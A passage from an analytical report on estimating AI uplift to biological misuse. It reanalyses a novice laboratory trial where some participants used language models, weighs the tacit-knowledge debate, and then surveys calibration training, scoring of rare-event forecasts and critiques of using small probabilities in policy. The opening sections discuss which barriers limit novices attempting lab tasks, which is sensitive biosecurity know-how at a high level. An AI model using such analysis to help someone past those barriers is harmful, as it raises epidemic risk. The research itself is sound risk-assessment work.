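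The records from Active Site's trial suggest the same difficulty. Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. Those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

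The models were also often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis of the trial by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, looked closely at the DNA task. Participants in this task had to choose materials and a method, which was mostly computer work, before they could begin the hands-on part.

| People in the AI group | Number |
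|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Only 29 people reached the hands-on part with a choice of materials that could have worked, and 12 of them completed the task, a success rate of 41%. The original analysis had put the rate at 21% because it counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, which made it look as though lack of hands-on skill had stopped the other 44. But many of the 56 had asked for several things, only some of them right, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

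Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice and that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose well, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. In the actual trial, a third of those who completed this task completed all three core tasks. At that rate, about eight people, or 11% of the AI group, would have completed all three.

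The difference between eight successes and five would still not be statistically significant. The estimate for the DNA task is probably too high, because the people who chose well were probably more capable than the rest. But the calculation leaves out the better advice that newer models would give on the other tasks. The reanalysis shows that the trial was a poor test of how much of a barrier hands-on skill alone is, but it doesn't show that better advice would have produced a large uplift.

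### The argument over tacit knowledge

Many people had read the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice, protects society from novices with chatbots. Olvera makes the general case for this view in *Tacit Knowledge*. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, so finding them was never the main difficulty. Biologists learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under their supervision, as plumbers and surgeons do. If the need for this training is the main obstacle, a system that supplies text can give only limited help, at least for now.

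Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, but may need years to learn to diagnose a failure that no document describes. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. They believe the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills.

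The trial gives some support to each side. Many participants failed at first to measure small volumes of liquid, Olvera's example of how hard simple things can be. On the second day, the organisers lowered the standard for moving on to the next tasks. By the end, though, 78% of the internet group had met the original standard, and 55% had learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

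On the other hand, over 90% of participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though the organisers had made it easier than a real project. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one continuous process. The degrees that Jia and colleagues count also went to people who had teachers, so the count doesn't show how quickly someone could learn alone and in secret.

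The two sides disagree mainly about whether a dangerous result requires expert judgement or only routine skill. A trial with a harmless virus cannot settle that, but it can show how far novices get with routine skills. According to the reanalysis, some of what looked like missing skill was really bad advice, which is the kind of obstacle that better models remove.

### What carries over to newer models

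The finding that AI made no measurable difference applies to models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several generations of better models, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with tools built around the models.

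The internet group's result should stay useful for longer than the AI group's, because it does not depend on which AI models exist. Righetti, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), argues that the trial settled much of an earlier disagreement about what novices can do without AI. Knowing this baseline will help researchers interpret later results, such as a finding that AI adds 15 percentage points.

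Righetti also says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. Participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and other people may need months to build useful tools around a new model, so a short trial could miss help that comes later. Active Site's participants could work on the tasks only during the sessions, for at most 156 hours in total, while a determined attacker could continue for a year. But an attacker would also have to find equipment and avoid attention, which the trial did not test.

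Righetti recommends repeating the trial about every six months to keep the evidence current, since developers released four new leading models while the trial was running. It cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of developing some of the leading biology benchmarks, and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is fairly cheap.

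Active Site is planning or running a new study of novices in 2026. The study should produce chat logs, notebooks and results for each task, according to *Active Site*, a MATS page describing research projects for fellows. No results appear to be public yet.

The forecasters who had seen the first trial expected little change. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Half of them forecast between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, or five people in a group of 77. These forecasts look too low now that the models no longer make some of the mistakes that held participants back.

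However, a repeat of the same size might not detect the improvement. If five people in the internet group succeeded again, about 13 in the AI group (17%) would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. That rate is well above the forecast for 2030. A trial with more participants, or with tasks that more people can finish, would be more likely to detect a smaller effect.

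## What calibration training improves

Forecasters greatly overestimated how many participants in the AI group of Active Site's trial would succeed. Calibration training is meant to teach people how much confidence to place in such predictions. Learners answer many questions, say how sure they are of each answer, and find out how often they were right.

### A training session

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, describe a commercial online course that takes three to four hours. In its two-choice questions, learners decide whether a statement is true and give a confidence between 50% (a pure guess) and 100%. In its interval questions, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, they give a lower and an upper limit that they are 90% sure contain the answer. The course teaches them to work through each question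 in the same way:

1. Give a first answer, starting with a very wide range if it is an interval question.
2. Check the stated confidence with an imaginary bet. One game pays $1,000 if the answer is right. The other pays $1,000 if a wheel comes up a winner, with a chance equal to the stated confidence. A learner who would rather spin the wheel is claiming too much confidence and should lower it until the two games seem equally attractive.
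3. Assume that the answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and adjust it.
4. After a set of questions, see the correct answers and compare the average confidence with the share that were right.
5. Adjust again and try a new set. The course has six sets in all.

The table shows what a good result might look like for an invented learner who answers 100 two-choice questions before training and 100 new ones after it. It sorts each set of answers into five groups of 20, from least to most confident. To keep the example simple, the learner gets the same share right in each group both times.

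| Group of 20 answers (invented data) | Share right, both times | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| Second | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Third | 65% | 80% | 70% |
| Fourth | 75% | 90% | 80% |
| Most confident | 85% | 100% | 90% |
| All 100 | 68% | 80% | 72% |

Before training, the learner was certain of 20 answers and got three of them wrong. Average overconfidence fell from 12 points to 4.

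### Calibration and discrimination

The learner in the table became better calibrated but no better at discrimination, the ability to tell more likely events from less likely ones. Training changed only the confidence the learner stated for each group. The share of right answers rises from 55% in the least confident group to 85% in the most confident, both before and after training.

Researchers often call discrimination "resolution". Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give a formula that separates it from calibration:

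Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the confidence in each group and the share right. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share right in each group and the overall share, 68%. Variability depends only on the overall share and is 0.68 × 0.32, or 0.218. For the invented learner,

before: 0.016 − 0.012 + 0.218 = 0.222

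after: 0.002 − 0.012 + 0.218 = 0.208

The score improves by 6%. Perfect calibration would bring it only to 0.206, so the learner has almost nothing more to gain from adjusting confidence. Further improvement would have to come from knowing more about the subject or getting better at noticing which answers are doubtful.

Real experts can have fairly good discrimination and poor calibration. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the scientists in charge of medical trials to forecast their own results. When a trial that met its main goal was compared with one that didn't, the successful trial had the higher forecast about 77% of the time. But the scientists gave their trials a 60% chance of success on average, and only 43% succeeded. Their Brier score was 0.25, no better than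 answering 50% every time. They were even further off about schedules, giving a 72% chance of finishing on time when 13% did.

### The Good Judgment Project's experiments

The best evidence that training works comes from a tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015, in which university teams forecast political and economic events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They randomly assigned some volunteers to receive training so they could isolate its effect.

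The training took less than an hour and had two versions in the first year. One taught people to start from reference classes, extend historical trends with care, average several estimates, use statistical models where they exist, and watch for common biases such as overconfidence. The other taught them to imagine a wider range of futures, question their assumptions, and check that the probabilities of all the outcomes added up to 100%. The project later merged the two, and in the third year it added advice on choosing questions and a section on political leaders and institutions.

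Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, compared the trained and untrained groups in all four years. They used an older form of the Brier score, which for yes-or-no questions is double the one defined earlier.

| Year | People untrained / trained | Score untrained | Score trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability version | 152 / 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
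| 1, scenario version | 152 / 113 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 194 / 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 / 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 / 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed this evidence, illustrates such scores with a perfectly calibrated person who is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time. That person scores 0.42. To improve to 0.38, they would have to be about 75% sure and right 75% of the time. That is a useful gain from an hour's work, but too small to make a poor forecaster excellent.

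The differences were statistically significant every year, although the evidence is weaker for newcomers after the first year. In the third year, for example, training improved newcomers' scores by only 3%, which could easily be chance, compared with 9% for people who had taken part before. Chang and colleagues also counted only people who had attempted more than 30 questions. They applied this filter after random assignment, so the trained and untrained groups may no longer have been fully comparable. But Mellers and colleagues found a clear benefit in the first year among nearly 1,600 people, without such a strict filter.

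### Which habits went with the gain

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the ten taught principles they had used to explain a forecast. Only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better scores. The 580 explanations that mentioned them had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all explanations with a ticked box (lower is better). The political principles showed no benefit as a group.

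The link between principles and accuracy is a correlation, because forecasters chose which principle to use on which question. Explanations that mentioned a post-mortem, a review of what went wrong, had an average score of 1.04, far worse than the rest. This is probably because people write reviews after bad forecasts, not because reviewing mistakes makes them worse. Similarly, people may have used comparison classes mostly when a good one was available, which would make using them look more effective than it is. That matters for unprecedented attacks, where good comparison classes are hard to find.

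### Training, teamwork and selection

The project chose superforecasters for their results, so they are not proof that anyone can learn to forecast well, though people often cite them as such. At the end of the first year, it put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, into five teams. The table gives the second-year scores that Mellers and colleagues reported for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the time a question was open.

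| Group | Score | Improvement over untrained individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained | 0.39 | – |
| Individuals, trained | 0.36 | 8% |
| Ordinary teams, untrained | 0.32 | 18% |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.28 | 28% |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.19 | 51% |

Working in a team helped about twice as much as training. In ordinary teams, training made a visible difference only in this middle period. Trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week (0.40 compared with 0.38, where lower is better), and the two groups did equally well in the last week.

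Superforecasters scored much better for several reasons that the project couldn't separate. They were talented, they worked with other talented people, and they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. No group of equally strong forecasters worked alone for comparison. Selection clearly mattered, though. According to AI Impacts, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which would be very unlikely if they had just been lucky. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) describes picking out the top performers each year and putting them in elite teams as the winning strategy.

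The effect of practice is harder to assess. People who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, and Chang and colleagues found that more frequent updating explained part of the benefit of training in the first and third years. But people weren't randomly assigned to update more, so the more dedicated forecasters may have both updated more often and been more accurate. Taking part for longer didn't seem to help. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that people in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first.

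### Better judgement or more caution?

Moore and colleagues analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts from the first three years. Training cut overconfidence from 4.3 points to 2.0 among people working alone and from 2.8 to 0.7 among those in teams. About two-thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from better accuracy. Since these forecasters started out overconfident, just telling them to be less sure might have achieved much of the same result.

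Kelly and Mandel gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts a commercial calibration course and tested them before and after it on the populations of large cities. The analysts began overconfident on interval questions and became much better calibrated, but they began underconfident on two-choice questions and became more so. Their accuracy on the two-choice questions fell from 80% to 76%, so their confidence must have fallen by more than four percentage points.

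Averaged over both kinds of question, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. The final average was close to zero because overconfidence on one task offset underconfidence on the other. When Kelly and Mandel ignored the direction of the errors, the average error fell only from 33 points to 19. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other, as they might have if the course had taught a general skill.

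Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people more cautious. They note that it included repeated warnings about overconfidence and much less about underconfidence. The study had no untrained group, so some of the change could have come from taking a second test. Still, the result should concern intelligence agencies in particular, because earlier research on more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian analysts found that they were already underconfident in their actual work.

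The Good Judgment Project's training seems to have done more than lower everyone's confidence by the same amount, which would have left resolution unchanged. Mellers and colleagues found that it improved both resolution and calibration. One plausible reason is that the project taught methods for making a forecast, such as finding a comparison class, while the commercial course concentrated on judging one's own certainty. Neither study tested that explanation.

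### Feedback and short courses

Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two experiments in which 610 and 871 people said which of two cities was larger and how sure they were. Some learned whether each answer was right. Others also received a score for each answer and a summary of their over- or underconfidence. Neither group became better calibrated, which suggests that a website couldn't cheaply train thousands of people just by showing them their results.

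A short app-based course did slightly better. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the harder version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The researchers call the result only a proof of concept.

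Medical studies also give mixed results. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* was a randomised experiment with 125 Dutch interns. Feedback on 20 chest X-rays brought their confidence closer to their accuracy on the next ten, but they may have improved at reading X-rays rather than at judging their own certainty. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, showing doctors the correct diagnosis didn't improve calibration on difficult cases, and it made them more underconfident about the cases they had got right.

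### What training could do for uplift forecasts

Training is most likely to help with the parts of an uplift forecast that resolve soon, such as when a model will pass a benchmark, how many novices will complete a laboratory task, or how much cybercrime victims will report losing next year. Forecasters can make many such predictions and learn from the results. They need to improve, since the median respondent in the 2025 survey of biological risk was at least five years too late about the virology test. But training may not help even with these forecasts. Kelly and Mandel cite a 2023 study of feedback training for forecasts of cancer trials as an exception to the general finding that feedback helps.

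Training also encourages people to give wider ranges, which should help with the inputs to a model like Righetti's. Widening a range can also change the average estimate. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% range of 0.1% to 1% for some yearly risk, then widens it after training to between 0.03% and 3%. If the distribution is lognormal, the median stays at about 0.3%, but the average doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%. The higher average is a correction if the first range was too narrow, but it overstates the risk if the analyst widened the range only because the course rewards wide ranges.

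A general shift towards caution could do more damage to a direct estimate of a rare event. Someone who is 99.7% sure that no attack will happen this year, and becomes 97% sure after a course on overconfidence, has raised their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%.

None of these experiments tested whether training improves forecasts of unprecedented attacks. They used city populations, football games, X-rays and political events, and IARPA avoided questions whose answers seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely. AI Impacts warns that the tournament does not directly show how predictable advanced AI is, or how useful reference classes are for predicting it. The claim that training would improve estimates of the risk of a deliberate epidemic is therefore an extrapolation.

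A single event would be a poor test of the training, as one of the tournament's surprises shows. In 2011, forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. Good forecasters started at about 20%, in line with the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals. Constant forecasts of 15% and 19% would have produced the same scores. But a forecaster who correctly gives 15% to many such events will score this badly on about one in seven of them.

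### A practice set for uplift forecasters

Someone who wants to practise for this kind of work could use questions close to the subject that have clear answers. *Quantified Intuitions*, a training website, offers both ordinary calibration questions and "pastcasting", in which people forecast events that have already happened but whose outcome they don't know. Pastcasting gives quick feedback, which matters because waiting for new trials would take years. A set might include the following:

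| Kind of question | Example | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|
| Two-choice, from published studies | Did people with AI score higher than people without it in this experiment? | At once |
| 90% range, from published studies | What share of the unaided group finished the task? | At once |
| Pastcasting | In January of a past year, how likely was it that a model would pass this test by June? | At once |
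| Benchmark | Will a new model beat the current best score on this biology test within three months? | Three months |
| Official statistics | What cybercrime losses will the FBI report for 2026? | When the FBI publishes them |
| Trial result | If a new trial of novices reports by the end of 2027, how many in the AI group will complete every core task? | By the end of 2027 |

The question set should mix easy and hard questions, so that learners can see both underconfidence and overconfidence and can't do well just by lowering every number. It should also draw on many separate studies. Ten questions about one trial aren't ten independent tests, because one unusual feature of the trial could make all ten forecasts wrong.

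Learners also need to answer many questions before their results are reliable. A perfectly calibrated person who gives twenty 90% ranges will miss four or more of the answers about 13% of the time, and may wrongly conclude that they are overconfident. With 100 ranges, chance typically moves the result by only about three percentage points.

The Brier score suits this kind of practice because people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90% (lower is better). Greenberg (2018) argues in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* that a score for training needs other qualities too. Martin and Mandel used a score designed to be more intuitive and still found no improvement, so learners should also practise the forecasting methods that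 the Good Judgment Project taught, starting with writing down a reference class before giving a number.

An organisation could find out whether the practice works by training a randomly chosen half of its forecasters first and testing everyone before training the rest. It should test them on new questions of several kinds and score calibration and discrimination separately. If the trained forecasters gave wider ranges but were no better at telling likely results from unlikely ones, the training would have taught them mainly to be cautious.

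## Whether very small probabilities can be checked

Calibration training gives people feedback on events that have a fair chance of happening. Most estimates of the yearly risk of an epidemic are below 2%, and at that level a forecaster can be wrong by a factor of five and still have an excellent record.

### An error that costs almost nothing

Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q. The forecaster's expected Brier score is

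p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is the score that even a perfect forecaster would expect, and the second is the penalty for error. If the true yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.3% and the forecaster says 1.5%, the penalty is (0.015 − 0.003)², or 0.000144. The penalty for saying 60% about an event with a 70% chance is 0.01, about 70 times as large, although 60% is much closer in relative terms. In a record that mixes ordinary and rare events, who looks more accurate therefore depends largely on the ordinary ones.

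The logarithmic score penalizes a missed rare event more heavily. It is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better.

| Forecast | Brier, no attack | Brier, attack | Logarithmic, no attack | Logarithmic, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| 0.3% | 0.000009 | 0.994 | 0.003 | 5.8 |
| 1.5% | 0.000225 | 0.970 | 0.015 | 4.2 |

If an attack happens, a forecaster who said 0% gets a Brier score only slightly worse than one who said 1.5%. Under the logarithmic score, the first forecaster gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) suggest this kind of scoring for extreme events because it penalizes people so heavily for missing them.

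### How many questions it takes

The logarithmic score also shows how much evidence it takes to tell two forecasters apart. Suppose one always says 0.3% and the other 1.5% on many independent questions about rare events. Each event that happens favours the second forecaster by five to one (0.015/0.003), while each that doesn't happen favours the first by only 1.012 to one (0.997/0.985). The logarithm of each ratio is the difference between the two forecasters' scores on that question, so adding up the differences gives the logarithm of the overall likelihood ratio.

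The average gain per question for the forecaster who is right is

if 0.3% is true: 0.997 × ln(1.012) − 0.003 × ln(5) ≈ 0.0072

if 1.5% is true: 0.015 × ln(5) − 0.985 × ln(1.012) ≈ 0.0122

The logarithm of 20-to-1 odds is ln(20), or about 3. Dividing 3 by the average gain per question gives about 410 questions if 0.3% is true and about 245 if 1.5% is true. Fewer questions are needed if 1.5% is true because events are more common, and each one is strong evidence. Reaching 20 to 1 still depends partly on luck, with about a 65% chance after 410 questions if 0.3% is true and about a 50% chance after 245 questions if 1.5% is true.

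The number of questions grows as the probabilities shrink, even if the two forecasts are still a factor of five apart.

| The two forecasts | Questions needed if the lower is true | Questions needed if the higher is true |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 15% | 38 | 23 |
| 0.3% and 1.5% | 410 | 245 |
| 0.03% and 0.15% | 4,200 | 2,500 |

At one question a year about a deliberate epidemic, it would take 410 years to ask 410 questions. The tournament that made superforecasters famous asked a little over 400 questions in four years, and its organisers chose to leave out rare events. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but say nobody knows how quickly.

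A tournament could collect enough questions by pooling many kinds of rare event, such as industrial accidents, disease outbreaks and sudden changes of government, or by using simulated worlds like those described earlier. The results would show which forecasters estimate small probabilities well in general. Someone would still have to judge whether that skill carries over to terrorism, where forecasters may know much less about the causes.

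### How the question changes the answer

The format of a question can change the answers by far more than a factor of five. The best-known example comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought superforecasters and experts together between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The organisers also asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events and then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

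| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. One example was the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Both medians are close to that figure, so people may have picked up the scale of their answers from the examples. The percentage format may instead push answers up, because people mostly use percentages for chances between 1% and 99%. The survey doesn't show which set of answers is closer to the truth.

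It also covered only members of the public. Experts and superforecasters work with probabilities more often and would probably change their answers less. But even a tenfold effect would reduce the experts' 0.3% estimate for a human-caused epidemic to 0.03%, a bigger change than the fivefold increase they expected from AI.

People also round their probabilities. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) describes how surveys have long had too many answers of 50%, many of which seem to mean "I don't know", along with peaks at 0% and 100%. The study randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to answer questions about their health by typing a number, by clicking on a line from 0% to 100%, or by clicking on a line that then magnified the area around the click. Both lines reduced the use of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people less comfortable with numbers. Answers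 given on the lines still correlated with people's health and behaviour, in some cases slightly better than typed answers did.

Rounding distorts answers most near zero. A person who believes the risk is 0.3% but must answer in whole percentages can only say that there is no risk or give a number more than three times too high. An earlier design enlarged the part of the scale between 0% and 1% for everyone, but critics objected that this encouraged low answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman report that a two-step version works better, in which everyone first sees an ordinary scale and only people who answer between 0% and 1% then see the enlarged part. In an earlier study, this reduced the number of zeros and made the answers better predictors of people's attitudes and behaviour. That is fairly weak evidence that the probabilities are accurate, since answers can predict behaviour well even if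 every one of them is ten times too high.

### Ways to ask for small probabilities

Several other remedies take little effort. For example, forecasters can compare the event with risks whose frequency they know, as long as both are measured over the same period. Comparing the yearly risk of an epidemic with the lifetime chance of dying from lightning, which is about 1 in 300,000, would be misleading, because a yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to 21% over 80 years. The comparisons should also include risks well above and well below the forecaster's first answer, to avoid pulling it in one direction.

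Forecasters can give each answer both as a percentage and as "1 in X", and reconsider if the second version looks wrong. They can also choose an order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. This makes them think about the factor of ten, which matters most, before the digits.

Consistency checks compare a forecaster's answers with one another. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% a year should put it at about 3% over ten years, unless they expect the annual risk to change. If they also put the annual risk of attacks by individuals at 0.25%, only a sixth of the total is left for everyone else, including states and careless laboratories. People often notice an error when they see what their answers imply written out.

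None of this requires an attack to happen, but consistent numbers can still be wrong. After its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute made it a research priority to find better methods for estimating small probabilities. Its public survey demonstrates the problem but doesn't solve it. A useful next experiment would randomly assign people to different formats and ask about rare events with known frequencies, to see which format produces the smallest errors.

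### The case against using such numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the most detailed argument that governments should ignore estimates of this kind. They are writing about human extinction caused by AI, and their argument has six main premises:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a probability has no authority by itself.
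2. Past cases can't provide the explanation, because extinction caused by AI has no useful reference class.
3. Theory can't provide it either. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because physics connects them to thousands of observed small impacts, but no such theory covers technology and politics.
4. This leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.
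5. Track records can't settle whom to believe, because skill at forecasting elections may not transfer, and because scores hardly punish people who overestimate rare events.
6. The errors probably lean upwards. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it, and the logarithmic score punishes a forecast that is too low much more than one that is too high.

They conclude that governments should choose policies that would do some good whichever estimate is right, even if the risk is negligible. They do not object to forecasts of nearer events, such as when AI will reach some benchmark or how it will affect jobs.

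The second and third premises are much weaker for a deliberate epidemic than for extinction. Natural pandemics, failed plots and laboratory trials all provide some evidence, and a step-by-step model can combine it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. The fourth premise is better supported, given the 200-fold gap between the top and bottom quarters of answers in the survey about the laboratory trial.

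To support the fifth, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Showing that the other is better would take about 100 million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. But these numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the difference between them. If both answer the same questions, their scores on ordinary events are identical and cancel out. The number then falls to roughly 100,000 with either score, and only about 1,000 of those questions concern events below 1%. A tournament that asked only that kind of question would be large and expensive, but it could detect the error, which they claim is undetectable in principle.

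The sixth premise is partly right about who chooses to study AI risk. The argument about scoring is less convincing. As Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote, a forecaster who is unsure between several probabilities gets the best expected score by reporting the average of those probabilities. A decision-maker also needs that average.

A reader's comment under the essay raises a different objection, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is both unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but people who would die in an epidemic have not agreed to that risk.

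A policy decision can imply a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would halve the risk of an epidemic that would do $1 trillion in damage. The safeguard is worth its cost if the yearly risk is above 0.02%, because half of 0.02% of $1 trillion is $100 million. A government that rejects it because of its cost is acting as if the risk were lower. If the government writes down its estimate, other people can at least dispute it. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) makes the more general point that beliefs about one-off events underlie policy decisions, such as whether to reduce a nuclear stockpile.

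This reply doesn't make the number accurate or refute the first premise. A government that cites "1.5%" as though someone had measured it would mislead the public. Publishing the range, the reasoning and the break-even point would be more honest.

### JASON's doubts about validation

The US defence department faced the same problem long before the current debate about AI, when it asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, whether models could anticipate catastrophic terrorism. The group's report, *Rare Events* (2009), concluded that nobody can validate a model of an event that has not happened, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". It found no credible method for anticipating attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and it rejected suggestions that the urgency of the threat justified lower scientific standards.

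JASON saw one possible approach, which was to study small events that are common enough to count and extrapolate to large ones. Seismologists do this with earthquakes, which become about ten times rarer with each step up the Richter scale. The method requires a model that correctly predicts the small events and relates their frequency to that of the large ones. Analysts also need good reason to think that small and large events come from the same process.

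To illustrate, JASON used a published analysis of 9,101 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2006. Attacks with at least ten times as many deaths were about 24 times rarer. Extending this line gave each deadly attack a chance of 0.0028% of killing at least 2,749 people, the recorded toll of the September 2001 attack on New York. At about 2,400 deadly attacks per decade,

expected number = 2,400 × 0.000028 ≈ 0.07

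which is also roughly the chance of at least one such attack in the following ten years. None occurred, but a forecast of 1% or 20% would have looked just as good. JASON also warned that the line says nothing about weapons that do not appear in the data, such as a nuclear bomb.

The same warning applies to epidemics. If the line is extended much further than JASON took it, it gives a yearly chance of about 0.005% for an attack with 100,000 deaths. That is about one-sixtieth of the 0.3% that experts gave for a human-caused epidemic. The experts' question included accidents, but the lower figure is doubtful mainly because it is based on bombs and guns, whose effects do not spread from person to person. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) adds that the record fluctuates most among the largest attacks, where there are the fewest cases, and that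 choosing the wrong curve can lead to severe underestimates.

JASON's objection rules out treating the output of a model like Righetti's as a tested prediction. It applies less strongly to the model's parts, and JASON recommended working on smaller questions that researchers can test, such as the one tested in the trial of 153 novices. JASON also thought that a model could be useful without predicting anything if it helped experts notice gaps in their reasoning, but wanted evidence that experts other than the model's creators found it helpful.

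### Yes-or-no forecasts of harms with no typical size

Nassim Taleb raises the different objection that even a perfectly calibrated probability may be the wrong quantity to forecast. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2020) points out that a yes-or-no question treats every event above a threshold as equally bad. This matters little when most events are close to a typical size, but a lot when the distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total harm, as with wars and pandemics.

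Let P(x) be the probability that harm exceeds x, and let K be the threshold in the question. The expected harm from events above K is

K × P(K) + the sum of P(x) over all x above K

where the sum is an integral if harm varies continuously. The yes-or-no forecast gives only P(K). In a common kind of fat tail, P(x) falls in proportion to x^(−α), and the average harm from events above K is then K × α/(α − 1). Suppose there is a 0.3% yearly chance that an epidemic kills more than 100,000 people. If α is 2, the average such epidemic kills 200,000, and the expected toll is 600 deaths a year. If α is 1.1, the average is 1.1 million and the expected toll is 3,300. Two forecasters could agree on the probability and disagree about the expected harm by a factor of more than five.

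When α is 1 or less, the mathematical average is infinite, although the world's population limits the real one. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put α for pandemics well below 1. They also show how a small error in probability can become a huge error in size. A fivefold error in a probability becomes a 2.2-fold error in the size of the event with that probability if α is 2, and a 25-fold error if α is 0.5.

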